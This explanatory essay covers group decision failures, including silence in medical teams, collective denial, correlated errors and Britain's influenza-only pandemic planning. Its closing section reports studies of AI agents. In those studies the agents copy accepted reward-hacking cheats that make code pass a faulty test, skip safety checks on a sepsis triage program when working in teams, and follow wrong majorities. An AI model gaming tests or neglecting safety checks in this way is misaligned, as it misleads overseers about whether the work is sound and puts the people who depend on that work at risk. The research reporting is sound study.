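A member of a group with a hidden profile may not realise that her fact matters. At other times, someone realises it but says nothing. The psychologist Michaela Kolbe told Medical Xpress' *Speaking up improves anaesthesiological treatment, study finds* (2012) that nurses who suspect a doctor's mistake may keep quiet because they aren't certain, because the doctor outranks them, or because they fear damaging the relationship, and that doctors stay silent for the same reasons. *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals*, a review of the research, cites several studies in which staff hesitated even when they knew that a patient was at risk. In one study, nurses saw raising concerns as risky and of little benefit. That is understandable, since a nurse takes the blame for a false alarm, while a correct one mostly benefits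 the patient.

Kolbe, Burtscher and colleagues (2012), in *Speaking Up Is Related to Better Team Performance in Simulated Anesthesia Inductions*, tested whether teams that spoke up more also performed better. As in Burtscher and colleagues' study of monitoring, they filmed 31 pairs of a nurse and a resident (a doctor training in a speciality) anaesthetising a simulated patient, with minor surprises such as a slow heartbeat. Two experienced anaesthetists scored each pair. Two observers measured the share of time each partner spent speaking up, which meant questioning, correcting or clarifying what the pair was doing. Neither the observers nor the anaesthetists knew what the researchers expected to find.

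Pairs performed better when the nurse spoke up more, which explained 18% of the variation in performance (p = 0.017). The result for residents was not statistically significant (19%, p = 0.053). The percentage is higher but the p-value is weaker, which suggests that the 19% covers both partners together. If so, the residents' speaking up added only about one percentage point.

The recordings also show how speaking up could have helped. When a nurse or resident questioned something, the partner tended to explain the procedure or change it. But a skilled nurse may both notice more problems and do the rest of the job better, so speaking up may not have caused the whole difference. The researchers also measured only what people said, so a quiet nurse might have been hiding a doubt or might have had none.

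Rank probably discourages people from speaking up, and a friendly superior may not be enough to overcome this. Friedman, Hayter and Everett (2015), in *Power and conflict*, put residents through a simulated breathing emergency in which a senior anaesthetist, following a script, made wrong decisions. The senior was domineering with some residents and inclusive with others, but this made no significant difference to how likely the residents were to speak up. In *The role of communication in the operating theatre*, a survey of trainee anaesthetists, 91% rejected the idea that junior staff should not question their seniors' decisions, although it is much easier to say this in a questionnaire than during an operation.

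One person's silence can also mislead others who have doubts. In what psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, members privately have doubts, but each takes the others' silence as a sign that they have none. Suppose a nurse thinks there is a 50% chance that a colleague shares her doubt, and the colleague says nothing. If people with doubts speak up 90% of the time, her estimate should fall to 9%. If they speak up only 20% of the time, it should fall only to 44%. A nurse who overestimates how freely her colleagues speak will conclude that she is almost alone. She then keeps quiet too, and her colleagues wrongly conclude that she has no doubts. Janis attributed self-censorship to loyalty to the group, but a wish not to look foolish in front of strangers would have the same effect.

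It is less clear how often people mistake silence for agreement. In *What Is Teamwork?*, a survey of a team that resuscitates newborns, 81% said they felt comfortable speaking up during a resuscitation, but only 59% thought their teammates did. People who believe their teammates are uncomfortable speaking up have good reason not to treat silence as agreement, but the survey doesn't show whether they act on that belief.

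### When other people's denial makes the truth harder to face

A group can ignore bad news even if all its members have heard it and nobody is afraid to speak. Roland Bénabou (2013) explains this with an economic model in *Groupthink: Collective Delusions in Organizations and Markets*. It assumes that people care about the hope or dread they feel beforehand as well as what eventually happens.

The members of a joint project each decide whether to carry on or stop. Each member's payoff is

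payoff = θ × [α × own action + (1 − α) × average action of the others].

Each member either carries on (1) or stops (0). The project's value, θ, is high if the news about it is good and low if the news is bad. The share α sets how much a member's payoff depends on her own action. Carrying on has a cost, c. While she waits for the outcome, she feels hope or dread equal to s times her expected payoff. After bad news, she can accept it and stop, or persuade herself that the news was good and carry on.

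In Bénabou's model, denial spreads through a group if, after bad news, everyone who carries on harms the others. The more of a member's colleagues are in denial, the worse her real prospects are and the more it hurts to face them. If carrying on still helps the others, her colleagues' misplaced optimism benefits her, which makes the bad news easier to accept. Bénabou calls this the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle.

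For example, suppose five business partners' decisions count equally, so α is 0.2. The project is worth 10 after good news, which arrives 90% of the time, and −10 after bad news. Carrying on costs 1, and s is 0.25. When the news is bad, each partner who carries on costs every partner 2.

Suppose bad news arrives and the other four partners accept it and stop. If the fifth partner also accepts it, she ends up with 0. If she denies it, she loses 1 by carrying on and will later lose 2 on the project, but in the meantime her hope of a payoff of 10 is worth 2.5 to her. Her total is then −0.5, so she is better off accepting the news.

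Now suppose the other four deny the news and carry on, which will cost her 8 whatever she does. If she accepts the news, her dread of that loss adds another −2, for a total of −10. If she denies it, she pays 1 and will lose 10, but for now she expects to gain 8, and that hope is worth 2. (She expects 8 rather than 10 because she knows she tends to ignore bad news, so she is only 90% sure the news was good.) Her total is −9, so she prefers denial.

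| | The other four accept the news | The other four deny it |
|---|---|---|
| She accepts it | 0 | −10 |
| She denies it | −0.5 | −9 |

Denial leaves her 3 worse off materially in both cases. Emotionally, it leaves her 2.5 better off when the others are realistic and 4 better off when they aren't, because then it also spares her the dread. The same five people could therefore settle into either realism or denial, each staying there because the others do, even though denial leaves them all 9 worse off after bad news.

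Bénabou shows that both outcomes are possible for some values of s if

(1 − q) × (θH − θL) < (1 − α) × (−θL),

where q is the chance of good news, and θH and θL are the project's values after good and bad news. For the five partners, the left side is 2 and the right side is 8. But both outcomes are possible only if s is between about 0.19 and 0.30. If the partners cared less about their feelings, they would all accept the news, and if they cared more, they would all deny it. The range of s over which denial can take hold grows as members depend more on one another's decisions, for example because their pensions and reputations are tied to the same firm.

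The model also allows some members to have more influence than others. If a manager's mistakes could cost the workers their jobs but the workers' mistakes hardly affect the manager, the workers tend to adopt the manager's realism or denial, and the manager is much less likely to adopt theirs. Once members have committed themselves, they refuse to listen to anyone who repeats the bad news, because hearing it would only take away their hope. Bénabou concludes that groups should set up protections for dissenters before anyone has a reason to silence them.

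Some evidence supports the model's assumptions about individuals. Bénabou cites experiments in which people adjusted their beliefs about their own intelligence or attractiveness less after bad news than after good. The evidence about organisations is thinner, and he acknowledged that nobody had yet formally studied wishful thinking at the level of a firm or market. His best example comes from the American housing bubble. Managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely than property lawyers or analysts of other industries to buy a home at the peak, and they were slower to sell as prices fell. They were risking their own money, which suggests they did not know the boom was about to end. However, they may have believed prices would keep rising because they all used the same data and forecasts, rather than because of wishful thinking.

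### Five judges who make the same mistake

Correlated errors are mistakes that people tend to make together because they rely on the same information, training or assumptions. Their effect is easiest to see with five judges who each have a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If they make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least three are right is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.837.

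If five judges are each right 70% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 83.7% of the time. This gain disappears when all five rely on one assumption and are right or wrong together, because the majority is then right only 70% of the time, the same as a single judge.

Correlated errors reduce the value of a unanimous verdict even more. One judge's answer is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as likely if it is true as if it is false, so it multiplies the odds in its favour by 2.3. Agreement among five independent judges multiplies the odds by 2.3 five times over, or by about 69 in total. If the five share an assumption, their agreement multiplies the odds by only 2.3. If someone initially gave a diagnosis a 10% chance of being right, agreement among five independent judges should raise that to 88%, but agreement among five who share an assumption should raise it to only 21%.

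Even a small chance that the judges share an assumption is enough to cause most of this damage. The middle column of the table is based on a 10% chance that all five judges rely on the same assumption and a 90% chance that they are independent.

| | Independent | 10% chance of a shared assumption | Certainly a shared assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority is right | 83.7% | 82.3% | 70% |
| All five agree and are wrong | 0.2% | 3.2% | 30% |
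| Unanimity multiplies the odds by | 69 | 6.9 | 2.3 |

The majority is right nearly as often as before, so the problem would barely show in its track record. But a unanimous verdict is now only a tenth as strong as evidence, because most unanimous mistakes come from the rare cases in which the judges share a wrong assumption. The toolpusher and the driller on the Deepwater Horizon may have shared one, and several answers from the same AI model may rest on one too.

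Hidden profiles can cause correlated errors too. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives the example of three people judging a suspect. All three know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows a different fact in the suspect's favour. Each person knows more evidence for guilt than for innocence and votes guilty, although together they have three facts for innocence and two for guilt. Anyone who treats the votes as independent will be confident of the wrong verdict. No way of counting the votes would reveal the mistake, but the three can discover it if they share their evidence.

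### When groups do better than individuals

Discussion often improves decisions. Kämmer and colleagues describe their earlier experiment, in which 88 medical students diagnosed six simulated patients who were short of breath. The students could order up to 30 pieces of information, such as a pulse rate or an X-ray. Those working alone were right 50% of the time and pairs 68% of the time. The researchers also paired up the answers of students who had worked alone. These artificial pairs were right 57% of the time, so the real pairs gained something from talking. But they did not gather better information, since they ordered neither more tests nor more relevant ones.

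To find out where the benefit came from, Kämmer and colleagues gave 109 students two later stages of the task separately. Pairs did slightly better than individuals at both, scoring 51% versus 44% at interpreting test results and 49% versus 43% at combining interpreted results into a diagnosis. The real pairs did about as well as the member of an artificial pair who had scored higher on a knowledge test. If each artificial pair had always gone with whichever member was right on that question, it would have scored 59% on interpretation and 64% on diagnosis, so the real pairs may often have failed to recognise which member was right.

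These results are compatible with the research on hidden profiles and silence. The students in each pair saw the same information, had equal rank and had no time limit, so neither had facts the other lacked or a superior to fear. Collaboration can also backfire when partners differ in ability. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* describes perception experiments in which working together helped pairs who were about equally good at the task but hurt pairs of unequal ability.

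Kämmer and colleagues also found that the pairs' wrong answers were less varied than those of students working alone. That may be partly because pairs made fewer mistakes. But if discussion makes the remaining mistakes more alike, a hospital that consults several pairs could get the same wrong diagnosis more than once.

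## How joint planning can prepare everyone for the wrong emergency

People can also come to share a mistake years before an emergency by planning for it together. A joint plan has to be based on some expectation of what will happen, and if that expectation is wrong, every organisation that trains with the plan learns the same mistake.

The United Kingdom's preparations for a pandemic are an unusually well-documented example. In 2019, people in Britain and abroad widely believed that the country was among the best prepared in the world. *Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the public inquiry into Covid-19, concluded that it had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Officials had spent years planning for influenza, but Covid-19 was caused by a coronavirus.

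### How one scenario became the plan

The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of government, kept a classified assessment of the emergencies that could hit the country. Its staff could not describe every possible emergency, so they grouped similar risks and wrote one "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each group, meant as an illustration rather than a prediction.

The two scenarios they wrote for infectious disease were an influenza pandemic and an outbreak of a new disease on the scale of SARS. SARS, a severe illness caused by a coronavirus, killed 774 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003. The table compares the two scenarios with the official UK figures for Covid-19 up to June 2023.

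| | Deaths | People ill |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza pandemic, 2014 assessment | 750,000 | Half the population |
| Influenza pandemic, 2016 assessment | 750,000 | 30 million |
| Influenza pandemic, 2019 assessment | 820,000 | 32.8 million |
| New disease, 2014 assessment | 200 | 2,000 |
| New disease, 2016 assessment | 101 to 1,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
| New disease, 2019 assessment | 200 | 2,000 |
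| Covid-19, actual | 225,668 | 22 million recorded cases |

Planners calculated the influenza figures by assuming that half the population, or 32.8 million people, would fall ill and that 2.5% of those people would die, which gives 820,000 deaths.

That scenario was severe enough. If Covid-19 had infected 90% of the UK's 67 million people and killed 0.67% to 1.18% of those infected, the range Hallett gives, roughly 400,000 to 700,000 people would have died. The real toll was lower partly because people stayed apart and vaccines arrived.

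Officials had no scenario for a new disease that could spread as widely as influenza but that a government might slow by testing, tracing and quarantine. In the new-disease scenario of the 2019 assessment, they assumed that basic contact tracing (finding the people an infected person has met) would control the disease. They left the effects of any response out of the influenza scenario because these were hard to predict.

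The figure of 200 deaths also looks more precise than the evidence supports. In 2013, the government's expert committee on dangerous pathogens advised that an outbreak like SARS was likely, but said it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond that. The Department of Health still used SARS as its only model for a new disease.

Influenza had topped the national list since 2005, and in 2011 the department built the country's only pandemic strategy around it. Its planners thought it would almost certainly "not be possible to contain or eradicate a new virus", so they planned to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in 15 weeks, perhaps half of them within three weeks. The government would encourage healthy people to carry on with normal life and use legal compulsion only as a last resort.

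Leaving the response out of a scenario is a reasonable way to find out how bad things could get. But the planners treated the resulting deaths as something to manage rather than prevent. This changed their framing of the problem, meaning their assumptions about what the problem was, which causes mattered and which responses to consider. They planned how to treat the sick and store the dead, and gave little thought to stopping people from catching the virus.

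The governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run their own health services, so they could have taken a different approach, but all three adopted the 2011 strategy. Scottish officials produced their own risk assessment, but mostly by replacing the UK's population figures with Scotland's. Because these three governments and the UK government shared an assumption, their agreement was little better evidence that the strategy was sound than one government's opinion.

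Officials then rehearsed the scenario in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation in October 2016 with more than 950 participants. The simulated influenza pandemic would infect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. The exercise began in the seventh week of the pandemic, so participants could practise moving patients out of hospital and dealing with the dead, but not stopping the virus early.

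Finally, officials judged their progress by the same scenario. After Cygnus, the government set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, whose work plan covered hospital triage, social care, mortuary capacity, staff absences and draft emergency laws. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the Inquiry that the board's existence reassured him. But the country could have completed every task in the plan and still had no way to trace contacts on a large scale.

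This could happen without anyone deciding that only influenza mattered. The risk assessment offered an illustrative scenario, the strategists needed a number to plan for, the exercise designers needed a plan to test, and the board needed a list of tasks. Each group could reasonably assume that the previous one had checked whether the scenario was the right one.

### Where the contrary evidence stopped

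The government already had evidence that people could stop a dangerous coronavirus. In 2005, the Health Protection Agency, then responsible for controlling infections, reported that countries with large SARS outbreaks had controlled them by tracing contacts and isolating people, without a vaccine, a rapid test or an effective treatment. In 2015, South Korea quarantined about 17,000 people during an outbreak of MERS, a deadlier disease caused by another coronavirus.

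British officials studied both diseases and recorded sensible lessons, but most of these were not acted on. The table lists some of the warnings and what happened to them.

| Date | Warning | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| December 2003 | A SARS exercise in Northern Ireland showed a need for more discussion of how to prevent the initial spread | Planners assumed in 2011 that containment would almost certainly fail |
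| 2010 | Deirdre Hine's review of the response to swine flu warned that people might read worst-case scenarios as predictions | The Cabinet Office kept influenza as its only pandemic-scale scenario |
| 2013 and 2014 | Mark Walport, the chief scientific adviser, complained three times that the risk assessment did too little to encourage prevention | Cabinet Office staff accepted the need for change, but Walport still called it "a work in progress" in 2023 |
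| February 2016 | Participants in Exercise Alice, on MERS, asked for a paper on South Korea and a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation | The health department assigned the tasks to nobody and completed neither |
| 2016 | Health officials had begun to investigate quarantine in East Asia | The department put the work on hold, where it remained in 2020 |
| February 2017 | Ministers asked for planning across several scenarios, and for work on keeping non-essential workers at home and on "more radical measures" | Officials left all three out of the readiness board's work plan two months later |

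Exercises Alice and Cygnus took place eight months apart. According to Hallett, nobody in the health department or its public health agency considered the two together and asked how the UK might slow a new disease that could cause a pandemic. This resembles a hidden profile, except that one department already had both parts of the answer.

Other organisations could not have made the connection, because they had not seen the evidence. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, did not learn of Exercise Alice until autumn 2022. Its chief executive said that knowing about the potential importance of quarantine would have changed local planning.

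Between 2008 and 2019, the national risk assessments repeatedly stated that the health department had a national plan for SARS, but that plan may never have existed. When the Inquiry asked for it, the government could not produce one, and the Inquiry received only interim plans written by two health agencies. Officials who believed that someone else had a SARS plan had no reason to write one, just as the physicians in Tschan and colleagues' simulation relied on whoever had read the chart.

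### Groupthink and the belief in readiness

Hallett wrote that groupthink often undermined the advice ministers received. She linked this to advisers having too little freedom to dissent and facing too little challenge from outside government. She found that ministers heard too narrow a range of scientific opinion and did not question it enough. She used the word more loosely than Janis did, to describe how the government organised its advice more than how the advisers thought.

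Some of the evidence fits groupthink. Sally Davies, England's chief medical officer from 2010 to 2019, could not recall any debate about including other diseases in the 2011 strategy. But advisers might have skipped that debate because they were afraid to object or because they had no objection. Walport did object, repeatedly and in writing, and officials agreed with him but then did little. He could already speak freely, but he needed someone with the power to change the assessment.

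Experts throughout the Western world also ranked influenza as the greatest threat of this kind. As with the belief in Iraq's weapons, pressure within one group can't easily explain their agreement. Most of these experts knew the same history, in which influenza had caused the pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. An incomplete shared mental model explains their choice better than groupthink does, although a lack of outside challenge may explain why the choice lasted so long.

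The government had direct evidence against the belief that Britain was well prepared. The report on Exercise Cygnus stated that the country's plans and capabilities were "currently not sufficient" for a severe influenza pandemic. Four months later, ministers discussed pandemic influenza at a meeting of the responsible committee without mentioning that conclusion, and the committee never met again.

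Outsiders shared the confidence, and the UK scored well in the 2019 Global Health Security Index, an international ranking of countries' readiness. Hallett remarks that the country was prepared only to carry out the 2011 strategy. The swine flu pandemic of 2009 and 2010 had also encouraged complacency. Officials had coped with it, but it was mild, with 457 recorded deaths in the UK, and put little strain on their plans.

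### How much the influenza scenario explains

The UK might have done badly simply because it had not finished preparing, even for the pandemic it had planned for. In June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons from Exercise Cygnus were still outstanding. The readiness board did not meet for a year from November 2018, while officials worked on Operation Yellowhammer, the plan for leaving the European Union without a deal. Hospitals were already full every winter.

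Even if the work had been finished, the board's plan, as Hallett describes it, would have improved hospital and social care without providing mass testing, mass contact tracing or quarantine. Public Health England, which succeeded the Health Protection Agency, considered a few hundred cases of a dangerous new disease "large scale". England's specialist centres for airborne diseases of this kind had eight beds in total.

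Lack of money and the narrow scenario also reinforced each other. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit, told the Inquiry that her staff did not have the capacity to work on several pandemic scenarios. Her explanation is plausible, but the omission was costly. The government has estimated that it will spend more than £376 billion because of Covid-19. Between 2009 and January 2020, it committed about £3.8 million to research projects that scientists could start as soon as a pandemic began.

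Preparing for influenza helped in some ways. Officials had drafted an emergency bill, done some of the work on managing large numbers of deaths, and stockpiled protective equipment. The health department's most senior official said that the country as a whole never ran out of equipment, although some places did not have the right kind. How well the 2011 strategy would have worked is harder to judge, because the government abandoned it almost immediately. The strategy stated that officials could adapt it to a disease such as SARS, but nobody seriously tried.

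Hancock called the strategy "woefully inadequate". He had been responsible for it for 18 months before the pandemic, so he had an interest in blaming a document he had inherited, but his main criticism is still worth taking seriously. He thought assuming nobody could stop the spread was a much bigger error than planning for influenza. If he is right, planners could have planned for the correct virus and still failed. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer during the pandemic, said he "half" agreed, because a country also needs a plan for when everything else has failed.

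South Korea and Taiwan provide the strongest evidence that different preparation would have helped. After MERS, South Korea added isolation beds and built a network of public and private laboratories that could quickly expand testing. It used both in January 2020 to find and isolate people with Covid-19. Taiwan, which had suffered from SARS, restricted travel early, traced contacts within days and required them to quarantine. David Heymann, an epidemiologist who advised the Inquiry, called this approach "good basic epidemiology and outbreak control".

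The successes of Taiwan and South Korea are not a controlled comparison, though. Both could control arrivals more easily because Taiwan is an island and South Korea's only land border is closed. Hallett's account of their responses also relies largely on a statement by Jeremy Hunt, Hancock's predecessor as health secretary, rather than a study comparing many countries. Still, it shows that some governments with recent experience of a coronavirus started from a different belief about what was possible and built the equipment to act on it.

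A plan for either SARS or influenza would have been wrong about something important in Covid-19, so planners who copied the SARS response exactly could also have been misled. Covid-19 and SARS are both caused by coronaviruses, but people with SARS rarely infected others without having symptoms. Infection without symptoms was common in Covid-19, as it is in influenza.

Hallett judged the planners with hindsight, which makes a coronavirus pandemic look more predictable than it was. She accepts that influenza was, and still is, the greatest single risk. Suppose an official in 2015 had thought there was an 80% chance that influenza would cause the next pandemic. That would have justified spending most of the budget on influenza, but not having no plan for a pandemic with another cause.

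One way to limit hindsight is to count only criticisms made before 2020. Hine, Walport, the participants in Exercise Alice and the ministers who met in February 2017 had between them questioned the single scenario, the neglect of prevention and the lack of work on quarantine. None of them predicted Covid-19, but they didn't need to, because each had noticed a gap that would have mattered in several kinds of pandemic.

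Hindsight is a bigger problem in judging lockdowns. Hallett criticises planners for not considering them in advance, but George Osborne, finance minister until 2016, said no Western finance ministry he knew of had planned for people staying at home for months. He thought nobody had considered this possible until China did it. Planners could have foreseen the need to limit contact between people without foreseeing how far governments would go.

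### What carries over to a different emergency

Operation Yellowhammer drew staff away from pandemic planning, but it also shows that preparation for one emergency can help in another. Oliver Dowden, a minister at the Cabinet Office, said the operation had given the government about 15,000 extra staff, whom it could move to the pandemic response. Officials had also learned more about supply chains, built closer relationships with industry and increased their stocks of critical medicines. Dowden was defending his own department's priorities and may have exaggerated the benefit, but these resources were useful in the pandemic even though officials had planned them for customs delays.

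By contrast, the aims of the influenza strategy were of little use once the government decided to suppress the virus. The table separates the parts of a plan that people can usually reuse from those that depend on the scenario.

| Part of the plan | British example | In a different emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Roles and contacts | Crisis meetings of ministers, local responders, links with suppliers | Mostly reusable |
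| Supplies and staff | Protective equipment, laboratories, medicines, trained officials | Reusable if they suit the threat and can expand |
| Authority | Emergency laws and spending powers | Reusable unless their authors tied them to one disease |
| Triggers | Signs that tell officials when to change their response | Officials need to check that the signs still mean the same thing |
| Aims | Coping with deaths while normal life continues | Leaders need to choose again |
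| Measures ruled out | Containment, and compulsion except as a last resort | Leaders need to reconsider them |

Roles that look reusable can still depend on the type of emergency. The UK assigned each type to a lead department, and pandemics belonged to the health department. The Treasury planned only for financial and economic emergencies, so it had no economic strategy for a pandemic. The choice of lead department had therefore also determined which consequences received attention. Supplies can be similarly specific. Antiviral drugs for influenza do little against a coronavirus, while a laboratory can test for either virus if its staff have the right chemicals.

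Planners should prepare more than the reusable parts. Deciding on aims and triggers in advance saves time, and officials who have equipment but no idea what to do with it may lose weeks arguing. Christopher Wormald, the senior official at the health department, told the Inquiry that the department had relied too much on plans and now thought in terms of flexible capabilities. Hallett wanted both plans and capabilities, and she wanted officials to work out the costs and benefits of different responses before they needed them. Lockdown shows the need for this work because, according to the epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse, the government had no guidelines for when to impose one and no clear expectation of what it would achieve.

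### What has changed since the pandemic

The UK government began widening its scenarios before the Inquiry reported, using more general ones for pandemics and new diseases in its 2022 risk assessment. In March 2026, it replaced its 2011 influenza strategy, which the Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* calls "outdated". Planners now start from the ways a disease can spread, such as through the air or by insects, rather than from one virus. The *Pandemic preparedness strategy* also warns that no two pandemics are identical, even if the same pathogen causes them.

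The government now intends to build some of what was missing in 2020. According to National Health Executive, it plans to expand mass testing and contact tracing, hold larger stocks of laboratory chemicals, and draft an "All Pandemic Hazards Bill" with legal options for different pathogens. Most of these preparations are reusable. The UK government states that the strategy is not a plan for responding to a pandemic, so the decisions about aims and triggers belong elsewhere. NHS England's *Pandemic preparedness & Exercise Pegasus* describes work on a separate response plan for each route of transmission, beginning with airborne diseases. Starting there is sensible, but if work on the other routes stalls, the country will again have a detailed plan for only one kind of pandemic.

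The Inquiry's later reports cover particular parts of the response. In July 2026, it criticised the waste of billions of pounds on protective equipment and recommended a pool of officials trained in emergency purchasing, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* (2026). Such officials would be useful in almost any crisis. In November, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* (2026) covered the measures that influenza planners had largely neglected. The Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025) describes the department's public dashboard on the recommendations, which should make it harder for officials to leave a task unassigned, as they did after Exercise Alice.

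In autumn 2025, the government held Exercise Pegasus, its first national pandemic exercise in nearly a decade. Thousands of people took part over three main days, on 18 September, 9 October and 30 October. The scenario was an outbreak of a new enterovirus from a fictional island. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. Participants responded first to the virus's emergence, then tried to contain it, and then to mitigate its effects, according to a ministerial statement published by Parallel Parliament (2025).

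Pegasus was therefore a broader test than Cygnus, whose participants had joined a pandemic that was already out of control. The unfamiliar virus also made it harder for Pegasus participants to rely on plans for influenza or memories of Covid-19. Local organisations had already found problems in a smaller rehearsal, Exercise Solaris. The MJ's *Pandemic pandemonium* reports that participants from 17 local groups of emergency services and councils complained in feedback of inconsistent guidance and a lack of resources.

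Officials used early findings from Pegasus in the 2026 strategy. Westminster Brief's *Exercise Pegasus 2025* reports that a minister told the House of Lords that a further phase, on recovery, would take place in summer 2026 and that the government would publish its findings in the winter. Ministers have said that the lessons will apply to a range of diseases, though the exercise used only one. Officials made a similar claim for the 2011 strategy, with the slogan "ready for flu, ready for anything". Whether the claim is truer this time depends on whether officials can tell which lessons would still hold if the next virus spread differently.

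## Groups of AI agents, and people who consult the same models

The governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland adopted the UK's influenza strategy, so four governments relied on one assumption. AI systems could create similar false agreement in two ways. AI agents, which are programs in which a language model plans a task and carries it out with tools such as a code editor, can copy one another's mistakes when they work together. Separate groups of people can also ask the same model for advice, or different models that tend to make the same mistakes, and treat the matching answers as independent.

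### Copying an accepted mistake

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests for checking the code required a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Vaid told the agents not to tailor their code to particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made its code return the wrong answer anyway. Most of the 17 experiments used a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

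When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. A program had labelled each entry "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid then showed agents the same cheat and changed only its status in the record. When the cheat was marked "accepted", 96% of agents copied it. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68% still copied it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats, but the cheats stayed visible in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one also cheated.

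Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating, but much more if they came early. After a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record hadn't labelled the cheat, and 82% cheated if the record had already labelled it as accepted. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents and planted one cheat in each network. Each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Three rounds after agents first saw the cheat, 30% were cheating if the honest agents stayed silent, and 12% if they posted warnings.

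These results show the spread of a bad practice, which differs from the spread of a wrong diagnosis. The copied code passed the test and honest code could not, so an agent could gain from copying without misunderstanding the problem, whereas a wrong diagnosis offers no such reward. Seeing an accepted cheat also had little effect beyond the conversation. When new agents took over with only their predecessors' notes, 39% cheated on a new problem if the predecessor had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if it hadn't. Not every model copied. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

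### Checks that no agent makes

A team of agents can also miss a mistake because each agent focuses only on its own part of the work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, each with a project manager and eight coders all running on the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to decide which goal to give up.

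The teams' programs missed more patients with sepsis than the single agents' programs did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and no more than 5 for the two least capable ones. But on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. An organisation therefore can't predict how a team will behave from the model's general ability or from how it behaves on its own.

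Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the teams' lower scores to diffusion of responsibility. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to discover that it was missing patients, and to try to fix it. Across the five models, teams scored 24 points lower on the sepsis task, and the gap shrank to 4 points after the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours. They used another language model to identify the behaviours in the agents' transcripts, and told it the outcome of each run. Hindsight may therefore have biased its judgements, a problem that also weakens research on groupthink, although the model had to quote evidence for each judgement. On the news task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

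The agents in the sepsis teams knew about both goals, but none took charge of whether the whole program was safe. Such neglect would let a wrong diagnosis go uncorrected, but these teams did not agree on one either, since the experiment involved no diagnosis. Adding a group chat or having agents review each other's work did not reliably fix the problem. The best fix was to put one coder in charge of the whole system's safety and have the manager write down what safety required.

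### Facts that agents do not mention

Hidden-profile tasks, which scatter the facts among group members, are closer to a diagnosis. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) wrote or adapted 65 of these tasks and tested 15 models on them. Groups of agents chose the right option 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. The researchers included most of the tasks only after checking that GPT-4.1 usually solved them with all the facts and usually failed with only some, so the size of the gap partly reflects how they chose the tasks.

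They also gave three of the tasks to groups of people.

| Correct choices | People | GPT-4.1 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion, with partial facts | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| After discussion | 38.5% | 23.3% |
| With all the facts from the start | 60.4% | 73.3% |

The agents used a full set of facts better than people did, but they were worse at putting one together through discussion. Discussion closed a little over half of the performance gap between partial and full information for people, but less than a third of it for the agents.

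The agents failed almost entirely because they didn't mention all the facts they knew. On 18 of the tasks, GPT-4.1 groups were right 3.7% of the time, but 92.6% of the time when the researchers made every agent disclose everything it knew at the start. People also seem to have trouble using the facts, since hardly anyone in Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's experiment chose well even after reading all of them. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed, but it suggests that making everyone share what they know may help agents more than it helps people.

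Larger groups of agents gained less from discussion, which raised accuracy by 35 points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven, although the study had only five tasks for groups of seven. The models tested, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are more than a year old, and newer ones may share more.

### Following a wrong majority

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after several actors had given the same wrong answer. People often went along with it. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, ran a similar test on 12 models with publicly available weights. Each model saw the same wrong answer from seven other participants. In some trials, the researchers told the model whether the others belonged to its own group or a different one. The table shows how often the models adopted the wrong answer,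 alongside results for people from a 1990 experiment by Abrams and colleagues.

| Source of the wrong answer | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Majority with no group label | 32% | 13.3% |
| Majority from one's own group | 58% | 16.7% |
| Majority from another group | 8% | 7.6% |

The models conformed less than people did, and asking them to reason step by step halved the first figure to 6.7%. But an ally helped them less. In Asch's experiments, one person who gave the right answer cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. When the models faced a majority from their own group, an ally from that group made almost no difference, and an ally from the other group raised conformity to 21.4%. A lone agent with the right diagnosis might therefore do less to keep its teammates from conforming than a lone person would.

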